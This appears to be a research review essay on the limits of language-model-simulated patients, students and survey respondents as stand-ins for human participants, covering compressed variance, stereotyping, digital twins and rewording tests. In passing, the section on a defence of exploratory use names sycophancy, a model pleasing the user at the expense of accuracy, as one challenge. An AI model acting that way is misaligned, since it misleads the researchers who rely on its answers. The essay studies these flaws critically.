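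Pretending to be ill doesn't by itself produce this pattern. In an earlier experiment, researchers asked healthy students to fake the after-effects of an injury for a refund of tuition fees. These students answered "not at all" 90% as often as injured students with the same totals, while the models, playing a genuinely injured student, did so at most 37% as often.

Clinicians who rate one patient at a time would have trouble noticing how similar simulated patients are to each other. For *TalkDep* (2025), two psychologists talked to 12 simulated depressed patients and rated them an average of 4.0 out of 5 for general conversation and 3.8 for how well they presented depression. When *The Average Patient* ran the same 12 personas on its 17 models, the personas still varied 1.6 to 4.8 times less than real respondents.

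The sameness also spoils tests of chatbots that assess patients. If every simulated patient has every symptom, a chatbot that always reports all of them gets a perfect score. Giving each simulated patient the symptoms of a real survey respondent solves much of this problem. These patients lacked 19% of the symptoms, and a working assessment program was right about 96% to 98% of symptoms, compared with 81% for one that always reported every symptom. Real profiles also restored half to two-thirds of the missing variety in interviews. This remedy is practical, but it is only available where somebody has already surveyed the people in question, because the variety comes from the human data.

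### Simulated users of medical chatbots

The best test of whether simulated users can stand in for real ones comes from general medicine. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 British adults and gave each up to two of ten written scenarios, describing conditions from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants had to decide what care they needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, and collected 600 responses from each group.

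When the three models were given the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and people without a chatbot did better than those with one. People with a chatbot chose the right care less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as those without one.

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient, in 300 conversations. The simulated users did much better than the real ones:

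| | Real users with a chatbot | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | below 34.5% | 60.7% |
| Chose the right care | below 44.2% | 57.3% |

The simulated users also failed to predict which scenarios real users would find difficult. If they had predicted this perfectly, real users' success rate would have been ten percentage points higher on scenarios where the simulated users' rate was ten points higher. For the choice of care, it was only two to three points higher, depending on the chatbot. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per chatbot, but they don't suggest that a developer could have skipped the human trial.

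The conversations suggest why. The researchers read 30 of them closely. In 16, the real user's first message left out information the chatbot needed, and in nine of those the user never added any more symptoms. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but users often didn't include it in their final answer. The simulated users also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten simulated users chose the right care or none did.

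The study is a limited guide to distressed people. The real participants were imagining an illness, none of the scenarios was about mental health, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier. Patients who are frightened or in pain could well explain their symptoms less clearly than the participants did, which would make the simulated users even less representative.

### Simulated therapy clients

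Real therapy clients often hold back, change their minds or reject advice. *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (2026) found that simulated clients disclosed their problems sooner and in a more orderly way than people playing clients. Counsellors therefore spent more time reflecting facts back to the simulated clients. With the human role-players, they had to guide the conversation more while the client worked out what was wrong. Because the role-players were also acting, the study can't show how either group compares with people in actual distress.

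Trainees and practising counsellors in *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025) noticed the same fault. They found the simulated patients realistic and became more confident with practice, but they asked for more resistance and ambivalence because most of the patients seemed ready to change. Patients like these give trainees little practice in working with reluctance, which is the harder part of the job.

Developers have begun to build less cooperative simulated clients. *PatientAct* (2026) bases its clients on psychological theory. On five-point scales, it scored 0.67 points higher than the best earlier method for the quality of resistance and 0.50 points higher for the pace of disclosure. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) trains a client on examples of different kinds of resistance and uses it to test counselling chatbots, most of which lost focus and made limited progress. These clients are useful for finding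 weaknesses that would not show up with an agreeable client. But the ratings don't establish that simulated clients resist as often as real clients do, or for the same reasons.

What trainees learn depends on what the simulated client reacts to. The randomised study that *The Average Patient* cites in favour of simulated practice had mixed results. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 94 novice counsellors to practise on simulated patients with or without automated feedback. The group with feedback got better at asking questions and reflecting back what the patient had said, by 0.32 to 0.39 standard deviations. The group without feedback gave fewer unhelpful suggestions, but its empathy fell by 0.52 standard deviations.

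Louie and colleagues think the patients' behaviour may account for both changes in the group without feedback. The simulated patients were consistently sceptical of suggestions, so trainees made fewer of them. But the patients reacted the same way to empathetic and cold remarks, and trainees gradually stopped trying to show empathy. The session lasted only 75 minutes and an automatic classifier scored the skills, so the loss of empathy might not last or carry over to real clients. The finding is still a good reason to check how a simulated client responds to empathy before trainees practise with it.

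## Attitudes, personality and differences between groups

Simulated patients with the same total score tend to have the same symptoms, and simulated surveys of attitudes and personality lose differences between people in similar ways. The problems include variance compression, in which simulated answers have a narrow spread; stereotyping, in which the simulation exaggerates differences between groups; and flattening, in which it loses differences within a group.

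In this invented example, six pupils in two groups rate from 1 to 10 how much they feel they belong at their school. The overall average is 6 in every row, and "spread" is the standard deviation.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap between group averages | Spread within each group | Overall spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real pupils | 3, 5, 7 | 5, 7, 9 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Stereotyping | 2, 4, 6 | 6, 8, 10 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
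| Flattening | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 7, 8 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Lost gap | 4, 6, 8 | 4, 6, 8 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Stereotyping and flattening | 4, 4, 4 | 8, 8, 8 | 4 | 0 | 2.0 |

The columns are connected, because

overall variance = variance within groups + variance between group averages.

Flattening lowers the first term and stereotyping raises the second. In the last row these effects almost cancel out, so a researcher who checked only the overall average and spread would approve a simulation in which every pupil is a copy of their group's average. Compression can also occur when a gap between groups disappears, as the racial differences did in Keough's depression scores.

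### Political attitudes

In an early study, *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the questions from 14 psychology studies, about 1,000 times each. In six of the studies, at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a central question, so those studies could not be analysed. On political orientation, 1,026 of 1,030 runs chose the most conservative option and the other four chose "moderate". Given a choice between $50 and a kiss from a film star, all 1,040 runs chose the kiss.

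These prompts contained no persona, however, so the runs don't count as different people. *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* (Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 a moral values questionnaire 1,000 times, and the variance of its answers was 43 to 121 times smaller than that of people from 19 populations. Those runs don't count as different people either, and neither result shows how well persona prompts work.

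In 2023, a group of political scientists tested persona prompts with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They wrote a persona that included party and ideology for each of 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Studies, and had the model rate how warmly that person felt towards various groups, from 0 to 100. Every simulated average was within one standard deviation of the human average, which is a loose test. There was evidence of stereotyping, as simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, by 10 to 20 points. There was also flattening, as ratings within the parties varied much less than real ones.

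The researchers then ran 22 regressions to estimate how each characteristic, such as age or education, was related to these feelings when the others were held constant. Of the coefficients from the simulated data, 48% differed significantly from the human ones. Of those that differed, 32% had the opposite sign, which is about 15% of all the coefficients. Someone using the simulated data to study which people dislike which groups would therefore have drawn some conclusions opposite to the truth, with no way of telling which ones.

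Newer models no longer give everyone the same answer, but they still rarely give some answers that people often choose. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations can worsen distributional fit* (2026) reports that a quarter of respondents were neutral on a question about vaccine safety. GPT-5.4-mini assigned that answer to nobody, Gemini 3 Flash to 1% of respondents and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 5%. GPT-5.4-mini's answers had about a quarter of the variance of people's answers, so they spread about half as widely. How much of the spread is lost depends on the model. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), GPT and Gemini kept much more of the spread than conventional statistical predictions did on two of three outcomes, while Claude stayed close to those predictions.

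### Identity groups

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, studied what simulated members of a group write as well as which option they choose. They collected free-text answers from 3,200 Americans and four models, covering 16 identities. Some of the Americans answered as members of a group, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. The researchers then measured whether the models' answers were more like the members' or the imitators'.

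The models' answers about what it is like to be a member of a group were often closer to outsiders' answers than to members' own. This was true in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Wang and colleagues call this misportrayal. They think this happens because people rarely state their identity in online text, so a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from someone who isn't blind.

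The models' answers also varied less than people's for nearly every group and measure. In 100 answers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 usually covered only three of five categories. The coding could explain part of that result, because participants classified their own answers while GPT-3.5 classified the models'. However, measures of the text itself also showed less variety. In one example, the models repeatedly mentioned people who ignore a non-binary person's pronouns, whereas a real participant explained using both "he" and "they".

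Language models sometimes understate group differences rather than exaggerating them as a stereotype would. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports that, with English prompts, differences between societies were 0.47 times as large in GPT-5's answers as in the survey, and 0.36 times as large in GPT-5.4's.

In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) had six recent models predict the life satisfaction of 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories from long survey profiles. Within income groups, the predictions spread 24% to 60% less widely than the real answers, and predicted satisfaction rose with income 10% to 31% more steeply than actual satisfaction. The models did preserve one subtle pattern, that life satisfaction varies more among poorer people than among richer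 people.

### Neuroticism on the Eysenck questionnaire

Compression also has exceptions. In *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?*, Ferreira, Amidei and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 826 students at Spanish universities, matching the ages and genders of a real sample. GPT-4o then answered a short Eysenck personality questionnaire as each student. The questionnaire has 24 yes-or-no items on four scales, each scored from 0 to 6. A high neuroticism score indicates low emotional stability. The Lie scale measures how much people present themselves in a good light, and in the Spanish version a low score means they do so more.

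| | Real average | Real spread | Simulated average | Simulated spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 2.52 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 2.33 |
| Extraversion | 4.56 | 1.83 | 2.21 | 2.67 |
| Psychoticism | 1.71 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Lie scale | 3.29 | 1.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The simulated students were more neurotic than the real ones and varied more. The extra spread isn't a sign of realism, because answers that are too consistent within each person can widen the spread of total scores. For extraversion, the simulated students had a mean of 2.21 and a standard deviation of 2.67. The largest possible standard deviation with that mean is 2.89, which would require every student to score either 0 or 6. The simulated figure is close to that limit, so most of the simulated students must have been entirely outgoing or entirely withdrawn.

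Women scored higher than men on neuroticism in both samples, by 0.58 points among real students and 0.85 among simulated ones. The gaps are similar in standard deviations (0.31 and 0.36). The simulation represented differences between fields of study much more crudely. Its 80 art and design students averaged 5.86 out of 6 for neuroticism, with a standard deviation of only 0.41, while science and engineering students averaged 2.03. Ferreira and colleagues note that earlier research also found higher neuroticism in the arts, and suggest that GPT-4o may be simulating personality profiles accurately. The direction may be right, but the simulation exaggerates the difference, since almost none of its art students are calm.

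They also warn that GPT-4o's preference for socially acceptable answers could make it underreport psychological distress. Its Lie scale scores support that concern, but its neuroticism scores are evidence against it.

### Digital twins as funhouse mirrors

Digital twins should be less prone to these faults because they start from a real person's own answers. Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*. Across 19 new studies, 1,784 members of the panel that Toubia and colleagues had used took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article and attitudes to hiring by algorithm. GPT-4.1 then acted as each participant's twin and answered the same questions, drawing on that person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions.

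For each outcome, the researchers correlated participants' answers with their twins' answers across people. The correlation averaged 0.20, which means the twins' answers typically accounted for about 4% of the differences between people.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
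| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| The person's full record | 74.8% | 0.20 |

The full record improved the correlation but hardly affected accuracy. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. If their twins answer 3 and 5, the order is right but each answer is one point off.

The researchers found five distortions by exploring the data, so these are less certain than the results of the correlation analysis, which they had planned in advance.

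The first is insufficient individuation, meaning the twins are too similar to one another. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed by an average of 0.25 from the real person's, but by only 0.18 from the answer GPT-4.1 gave without any information about the person.

The evidence for stereotyping is weaker. The twins' answers differed by only 0.13 from those of simulations given demographics alone, which suggests that the twins' answers depend heavily on demographics. But this comparison doesn't test whether gaps between groups were larger among twins than among people. Two versions of the same model would probably give similar answers in any case, and part of the difference between twins and people comes from inconsistency in people's own answers.

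Peng and colleagues call the third distortion representation bias. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. If twins' answers cluster near the middle, moderates will be easier to match. Clustering doesn't obviously explain the higher accuracy for richer and better-educated people, which could come from the model's training text.

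The fourth distortion is ideological. Compared with their human counterparts, the twins gave answers that showed more trust in other people, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, more acceptance of hiring algorithms and a weaker sense that online targeting is intrusive. Correlations were also lower on questions where one answer is more socially desirable, and the twins seemed to give that answer more often. This matters for distress because many people are embarrassed to admit that they are lonely or not coping.

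The last distortion is hyper-rationality, in which twins know more and reason better than people do. They tended to answer perfectly on factual questions that people often got wrong. They also failed to show a default effect (the tendency to stay with a preselected option) in an unpublished experiment, but showed a strong one in a classic experiment. The model had probably learned the classic result from its training text, so reproducing famous results is poor evidence that twins will behave like people in a new experiment.

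### A school survey on belonging

Suppose a school wants to know whether its 200 pupils feel that they belong. To save time, it simulates them from their age, gender and family income instead of asking them. These figures are invented:

| Rating from 1 to 10 | Real pupils | Simulated pupils |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 6 | 0 | 50 |
| 7 | 100 | 90 |
| 8 | 80 | 50 |
| Average | 6.9 | 6.9 |
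| Standard deviation | 1.7 | 0.8 |

The simulated spread is about half the real one, well within the range that Powdthavee found. Because the simulated ratings have a healthy average and none is below 5, the head teacher misses the one pupil in ten who is miserable and decides that the school doesn't need another counsellor.

Breaking the results down by group may not help. If the 20 pupils are unhappy because classmates bully them, they could be of any age, gender or income, and nothing in the persona prompt would identify them. If 15 of them belong to a group of 30 recent immigrants, the simulation might give all 30 a low rating because of stereotyping. The school would then single out 15 contented pupils for help and overlook the five unhappy pupils outside the group.

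In Powdthavee's study, the models broadly identified the income groups in which very low life satisfaction was most common, though they often got the percentages wrong. This suggests a more modest use for such simulations, which could help a school decide which pupils to ask first. Wang and colleagues would still object to leaving the pupils out altogether, because more accurate answers wouldn't remove the harm of speaking for people instead of asking them.

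### Can richer data bring the differences back?

Supporters of simulation can reply that most persona prompts leave out what makes people different, and that researchers should supply more of it. There is good evidence that this restores some variation. Adding interviews and survey answers did so in the study by Park, Zou and colleagues. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), which simulated company finance chiefs, the ratio of simulated to real disagreement was 0.26 for first-time respondents and 0.90 for those with a history in the data.

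Better prompts have helped less. Wang and colleagues found that simulated Black men and women often answered more like real ones when the prompt used a typical name, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man" or "Black woman". They also raised the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. When the temperature was high enough for GPT-4's wording to vary as much as people's, it produced nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's did.

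A realistic spread of answers doesn't mean that each simulated person matches the right human. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) tested this on the data from Peng and colleagues' studies. It subtracted the average human answer to each question from every answer to that question, which left only how each person differed from the average. GPT-4.1's predictions explained 0.10% of the variance in these differences with no personal information, 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with the full record. People's repeated answers to other questions suggest that about 61% of the variance is stable enough to predict, so even with the full record, more than nine-tenths of the predictable variance remained unexplained.

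Ahn and colleagues also predicted each person's answer using the average of other people's answers to the same question. This scored 76.9%, compared with 75.8% for the twins. It also beat the twins on Toubia and colleagues' 17 tasks, by 75.6% to 72.7%, so measured against this baseline, the twins no longer close any of the gap to people's own consistency. The comparison is a little unfair to the twins because they can answer a question that nobody has been asked before, whereas the average requires human answers to it.

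How much a richer record helps depends on whether it contains something close to the question. In the Toubia data, GPT-4.1-mini predicted 13.4% of the variance in people's question-specific differences on ten policy questions, but only 0.4% on 29 others. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) describes a similar contrast, with nearly normal variance on partisan questions and severe compression on questions of personal judgment. Peng and colleagues' question about lack of control is an encouraging exception, as the full record raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, probably because it already included people's answers about anxiety and depression. A school would have such answers only if it had already asked its pupils about their distress.

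Attempts to widen the spread can also make individual predictions worse. Someone who knows little about a person should guess close to the average, and the most accurate guesses follow a simple rule:

spread of best guesses = correlation with real answers × spread of real answers.

If guesses correlate with real answers at 0.20, the best guesses spread only a fifth as widely as the real answers, and any extra spread adds error. This is why ordinary regression also compresses answers, as Powdthavee found. Powdthavee's prompt asked how each person "would most likely answer", which favors cautious guesses. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, the typical spread of the model's answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the share of variance the model explained through question-specific differences fell from 4.3% to 1.7%.

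A fine-tuned simulation of the school might therefore contain 20 miserable pupils, but most of them would not be the twins of the pupils who are actually miserable. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.20, a school that offered help to the 20 pupils whose twins scored lowest would reach three or four of its 20 unhappiest pupils, compared with two if it picked names at random. With a correlation of 0.56, the twins' result for lack of control, it would reach about seven.

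## Whether better models would remove the errors

Many of the simulated students, patients and survey respondents described so far came from models that are now old, or that researchers chose because they were cheap, so the errors might disappear as models improve. Critics of simulation make a modest claim, that present models fail as psychological proxies, and a strong claim, that the nature of language models prevents any of them from succeeding. A simulated school without any miserable pupils supports the modest claim, but it supports the strong one only if nobody could ever remove the cause of the error.

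### The argument from lived experience

Ciringione and colleagues propose a cause of that kind. They argue that maths anxiety comes from emotional experience and personal memories, while language models have only patterns of words to work from, and they call this "a fundamental boundary" for simulated students. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Anxiety reorganises a person's memory through experience.
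2. Language models learn only from text.
3. Text does not carry that organisation.
4. So a language model's simulations must miss it.

The first premise is plausible, but the Trento data can't establish it. The team measured anxiety and associations at a single point in time, and they accept that existing associations could instead make some students prone to anxiety. That would weaken the argument, because a child can pick up associations from what parents and teachers say about maths, and text contains many such remarks. The team's account of avoidance also fits the data poorly. It predicts that anxious students, who avoid maths, will form fewer associations with it, but the number of links to "math" was not significantly related to maths anxiety in either human sample. The predicted pattern did appear, weakly, in GPT-3.5's simulated students (a correlation of −0.15), who have no history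 of avoiding maths.

Taken literally, the second premise is false, because developers also train models on images, sound and people's ratings of replies, and Centaur learned from millions of recorded choices. A defender can restate the premise as "no model has ever been nervous before an exam", which is true. Zhicheng Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, makes this point with a thought experiment about Mary, who has studied everything about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Lin also cites people blind from birth, who can infer what animals look like from other facts about them, but whose answers don't fully match those of sighted people, especially on colour. This suggests that some knowledge, but not all, can be learned without experience.

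The argument therefore depends on the third premise, which experiments can test. The change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o counts against the absolute form of that premise. The link found in humans between maths anxiety and associations with "anxiety" was absent from GPT-3.5 but faintly present in GPT-4o, though neither model had sat an exam. Ciringione and colleagues think GPT-4o probably handles context better and has seen "more affect-rich data". If they are right, models can learn at least some of the organisation from text.

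Other studies also suggest that text contains a good deal of information about distress. Onysk and Huys, for example, could estimate people's mood from a few sentences. Even the wording of a questionnaire contains information about how people will answer it. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) compares three recent models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Luna, with simple measures of how similar two questions are in meaning. The models did not always predict survey answers better than these measures.

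It is also hard to say what missing experience would look like. *Cognitive networks reconstruct mindsets about STEM subjects and educational contexts* reports that highly anxious students' associations with quantitative subjects were less concrete than expected by chance, so vague, abstract words in a simulation don't prove that experience is missing.

Text does not contain a particular student's history if nobody has written it down, but an experienced psychologist who knew only the student's age and gender would not know it either.

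Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because a proxy has to give the answers people would give but can arrive at them differently. An actuary can predict how many widowers will die within a year of their wives without ever having been bereaved. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*, the published version of Lin's argument, distinguishes functional equivalence (the same outputs) from mechanistic equivalence (the same processes).

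Schröder and colleagues make a more rigorous argument for the strong claim by citing a mathematical proof by van Rooij and colleagues. The proof shows that it is computationally infeasible to find, from observations alone, a model that responds as humans do to every possible input. Any model found this way will therefore fail on some inputs. But a university that wants to simulate one questionnaire in one population doesn't need a model that handles every possible input, and the proof doesn't show that the model would fail on the inputs the university does need.

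### Small changes of wording, large changes of meaning

Schröder and colleagues argue that because a model learns from sequences of tokens, it should cope with new text that looks like its training text, but nothing guarantees that it will cope with text that looks familiar but means something new. Psychologists need models with that second ability, because there is little point in running an experiment whose results are already known.

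To test this, they took 30 of the moral scenarios on which GPT-3.5's ratings had closely matched people's in Dillion and colleagues' study, and changed a few words or a single letter in each. They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded set, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets ten times, without a persona. The instructions told both people and models that some scenarios would seem strange and that the odd words were not mistakes.

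| Original | Reworded | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | rightfully convicted | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon to win | running in it to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
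| Driving an hour out of one's way for a friend | a second | 3.14 → 3.01 | 3.78 → 3.76 |

GPT-4o-mini thus rated running a marathon in order to win as almost maximally unethical. People's average moved from one side of zero to the other on eight of the 30 scenarios, and GPT-4o-mini's on none. The other models did somewhat better:

| | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating |
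|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

Centaur predicts people's choices well in laboratory tasks, but here it did no better than Llama, the model it is based on.

The near-perfect agreement on the original wording is less impressive because people rated every original scenario as clearly good or clearly bad. A program that only sorted the 30 scenarios into good and bad would also have correlated 0.99 with people's ratings. The rewording produced scenarios in between, which are a harder test.

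The human ratings aren't a perfect standard either. People gave an average rating of 1.76 to helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection, so some of them must have missed the changed wording too. For Llama and Centaur, one of the two main tests was inconclusive. Their ratings of the old and new wordings were more strongly correlated than people's, but the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests.

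The experiment is good evidence for the modest claim about these four models, but weaker evidence for the strong one. All four learned from tokens, yet Llama's ratings moved almost three times as far as GPT-4o-mini's, so learning from tokens doesn't determine the size of the failure. Repeating the test on a current model would take little effort, but it would need new rewordings because the original ones are public and may now be in the training data.

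### Six fallacies

Zhicheng Lin's case is mostly about how researchers interpret results. It names six fallacies:

1. equating the prediction of tokens with human intelligence
2. treating the model as the average human
3. taking agreement between model and people as an explanation of people
4. attributing feelings and intentions to the model
5. treating labels such as "Black woman" as if they fixed how someone thinks
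6. substituting the model's data for human evidence

The second and third matter most for research on distress.

Lin gives several reasons to doubt that a model blends everyone's writing into a typical view, as researchers assume when they treat it as the average human. Developers try to build models that outperform people, and GPT-4 beat them on well-known reasoning puzzles that most people get wrong. The training text over-represents Western, educated, young and outspoken people, and more of it comes from recent years than from earlier ones. Even representative text wouldn't be enough, because developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its replies. Lin cites research in which models scored uniformly high in agreeableness and low in neuroticism.

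Adding a constant to every neuroticism score would not reliably correct the error, because its direction depends on the prompt. When GPT-4o played Spanish students in Ferreira and colleagues' study, it scored higher on neuroticism than the real students did. A correction that works for one persona may therefore make another's scores less accurate.

The third fallacy is to conclude, when a model's answers really do match people's, that the model reaches them the way people do or for the same reasons. Lin objects that different mechanisms can produce the same result, just as a digital clock and a mechanical clock both tell the time.

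For example, in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026), two human samples and five models used a 1-to-6 scale to rate the character and motives of a doctor who either kept silent about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The table shows how ratings changed when the doctor reported the fraud, with the human ratings taken from the first sample.

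| | People | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acting from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanting to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

The models' average ratings of character correlated with people's at 0.90 or more in this sample, but a high correlation is easy to get with only four averages to compare. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.92 even though it rated staying silent and going to the newspaper the same. People thought better of a doctor who spoke up than of one who stayed silent, but they also suspected more hostility and saw no greater wish to help. Every model rated the doctor who spoke up as much kinder than the silent one.

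A simulation of students could likewise reproduce their anxiety but get its causes wrong. Wu and Dreher do not establish why the models differ from people. Asking a model to explain its answer wouldn't settle this, because the explanation may not reflect what produced the answer.

Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, suggests that researchers who trust simulations should test them on more complex patterns of behaviour, and that researchers who don't should compare the processes inside models with those in people.

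### A defence of exploratory use

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, accept most of these faults and deny that they are permanent. They list five challenges, all of which they call tractable:

- diversity: simulated answers vary too little
- bias: the simulation is systematically wrong about particular groups
- sycophancy: the model pleases the user at the expense of accuracy
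- alienness: human-looking answers come from unhuman processes
- generalisation: accuracy drops on unfamiliar questions and populations

They propose existing remedies for the first three, such as building prompts from interviews or asking the model to forecast answers as an expert instead of playing the person. They admit that these methods may not fully solve the last two, and hope that better theory and more capable models will help. In response to critics who argue from principle, they say that theory can settle only so much and that the question needs testing.

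The best evidence for the view that better models would remove the errors is how quickly newer models overcame earlier limits. Two versions of GPT-3 predicted the treatment effects in Hewitt and colleagues' experiments with adjusted correlations of −0.09 and 0.25. GPT-3.5 reached 0.82 and GPT-4 reached 0.91. A critic who had tested only GPT-3 could have mistaken its failure for a limit of language models in general.

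Anthis and colleagues don't recommend replacing participants now, but they defend using simulations in pilot and exploratory studies, where a false lead does little harm because a human study will expose it. This is sensible for false leads, but a simulation can also wrongly dismiss a useful question or treatment, which may then never reach a human study.

They also asked researchers to register simulated results before collecting human data, which they had not yet seen anyone do. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) did this in July 2026, registering GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 new questions in a survey of the Baltimore area. The predictions came from simulated versions of 1,271 people who had answered the previous year's survey. Then 1,161 residents answered the actual survey. The table shows how well the simulation ranked the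 questions, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and how well one random half of the residents predicted the other.

| Questions ranked by | Simulation | Half the residents against the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Gap between city and county | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gap between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Gap between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |
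| Spread of answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |

Two simple statistical predictions from the previous year's answers scored only about 0.2 for the averages, so the simulation would have been useful for choosing questions that aren't too easy to agree with. But it was poor at identifying items on which people differ, and someone designing a distress questionnaire wants items on which a few people give extreme answers. Fine-tuning on an earlier survey raised the simulation's score for the spread of answers to 0.44.

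### What causes the errors

Researchers have tested some of the proposed causes and only guessed at others.

The best-tested possible source of these errors is the training that turns a raw text predictor (a base model) into a helpful assistant. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with the assistants made from them, using records of 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. The assistant predicted people's responses less well in almost every pair. The average differences were small, from 0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations depending on the kind of training. But in Qwen, a family of open Chinese models, the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Even though the Qwen base models kept getting better at predicting people, a more capable assistant can be a worse stand-in for them.

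Further training doesn't have to do this. Centaur, which learned from human choices, improved by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks outside its training. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) similarly reports that training on what people had written made a model's responses harder to distinguish from human ones and brought the variety of those responses closer to the human level, whereas training on what people prefer to read did not by itself make a model more human-like and could make it less so. This part of the error is fixable, although companies that sell assistants have little commercial reason to fix it.

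However, assistant training may not explain the errors on depression questionnaires. *SimBench* (2025) compares 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and finds that tuning helps on questions where most people agree but hurts where they are divided. It measures division from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (all answers are equally common), and tuning starts to hurt at about 0.8. On the PHQ-8, three-quarters of American adults' answers were "not at all", so its level of division is at most 0.6. Instruction tuning should therefore have improved the simulated depression scores on average, but they were still far too high.

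None of these comparisons isolates agreeableness, because they test later training as a whole, which also teaches a model to follow instructions and reason correctly. Anthis and colleagues found that none of the studies they reviewed discussed sycophancy explicitly.

Adding detail to a thin persona prompt helps if the detail bears on what is being predicted. Park and colleagues' simulations improved considerably when the prompt included a long interview. But when Binz and colleagues added participants' age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers, predictions of individuals' responses changed by no more than 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. The results probably differ because the two teams were predicting different things. An interview about someone's life and views helps a lot in predicting their answers to an attitude survey, whereas age and nationality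 are of little help in predicting the next choice in a laboratory task, particularly when the model has already been given the earlier ones.

What people write about distress is a plausible cause of the errors, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. If people seldom write that they are free of a problem, as Onysk and Huys suggest, a model trained on their text might well simulate everyone as mildly depressed. It might also be less accurate for groups who write less. Smith (2026) found in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, written for the Pew Research Center, that digital twins were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults, but uneven training text is only one possible reason. Researchers could test the effect of writing about distress by changing how much of it is in the training data and checking whether the simulated scores change. Some developers publish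 everything needed to rebuild their models, so the experiment is possible.

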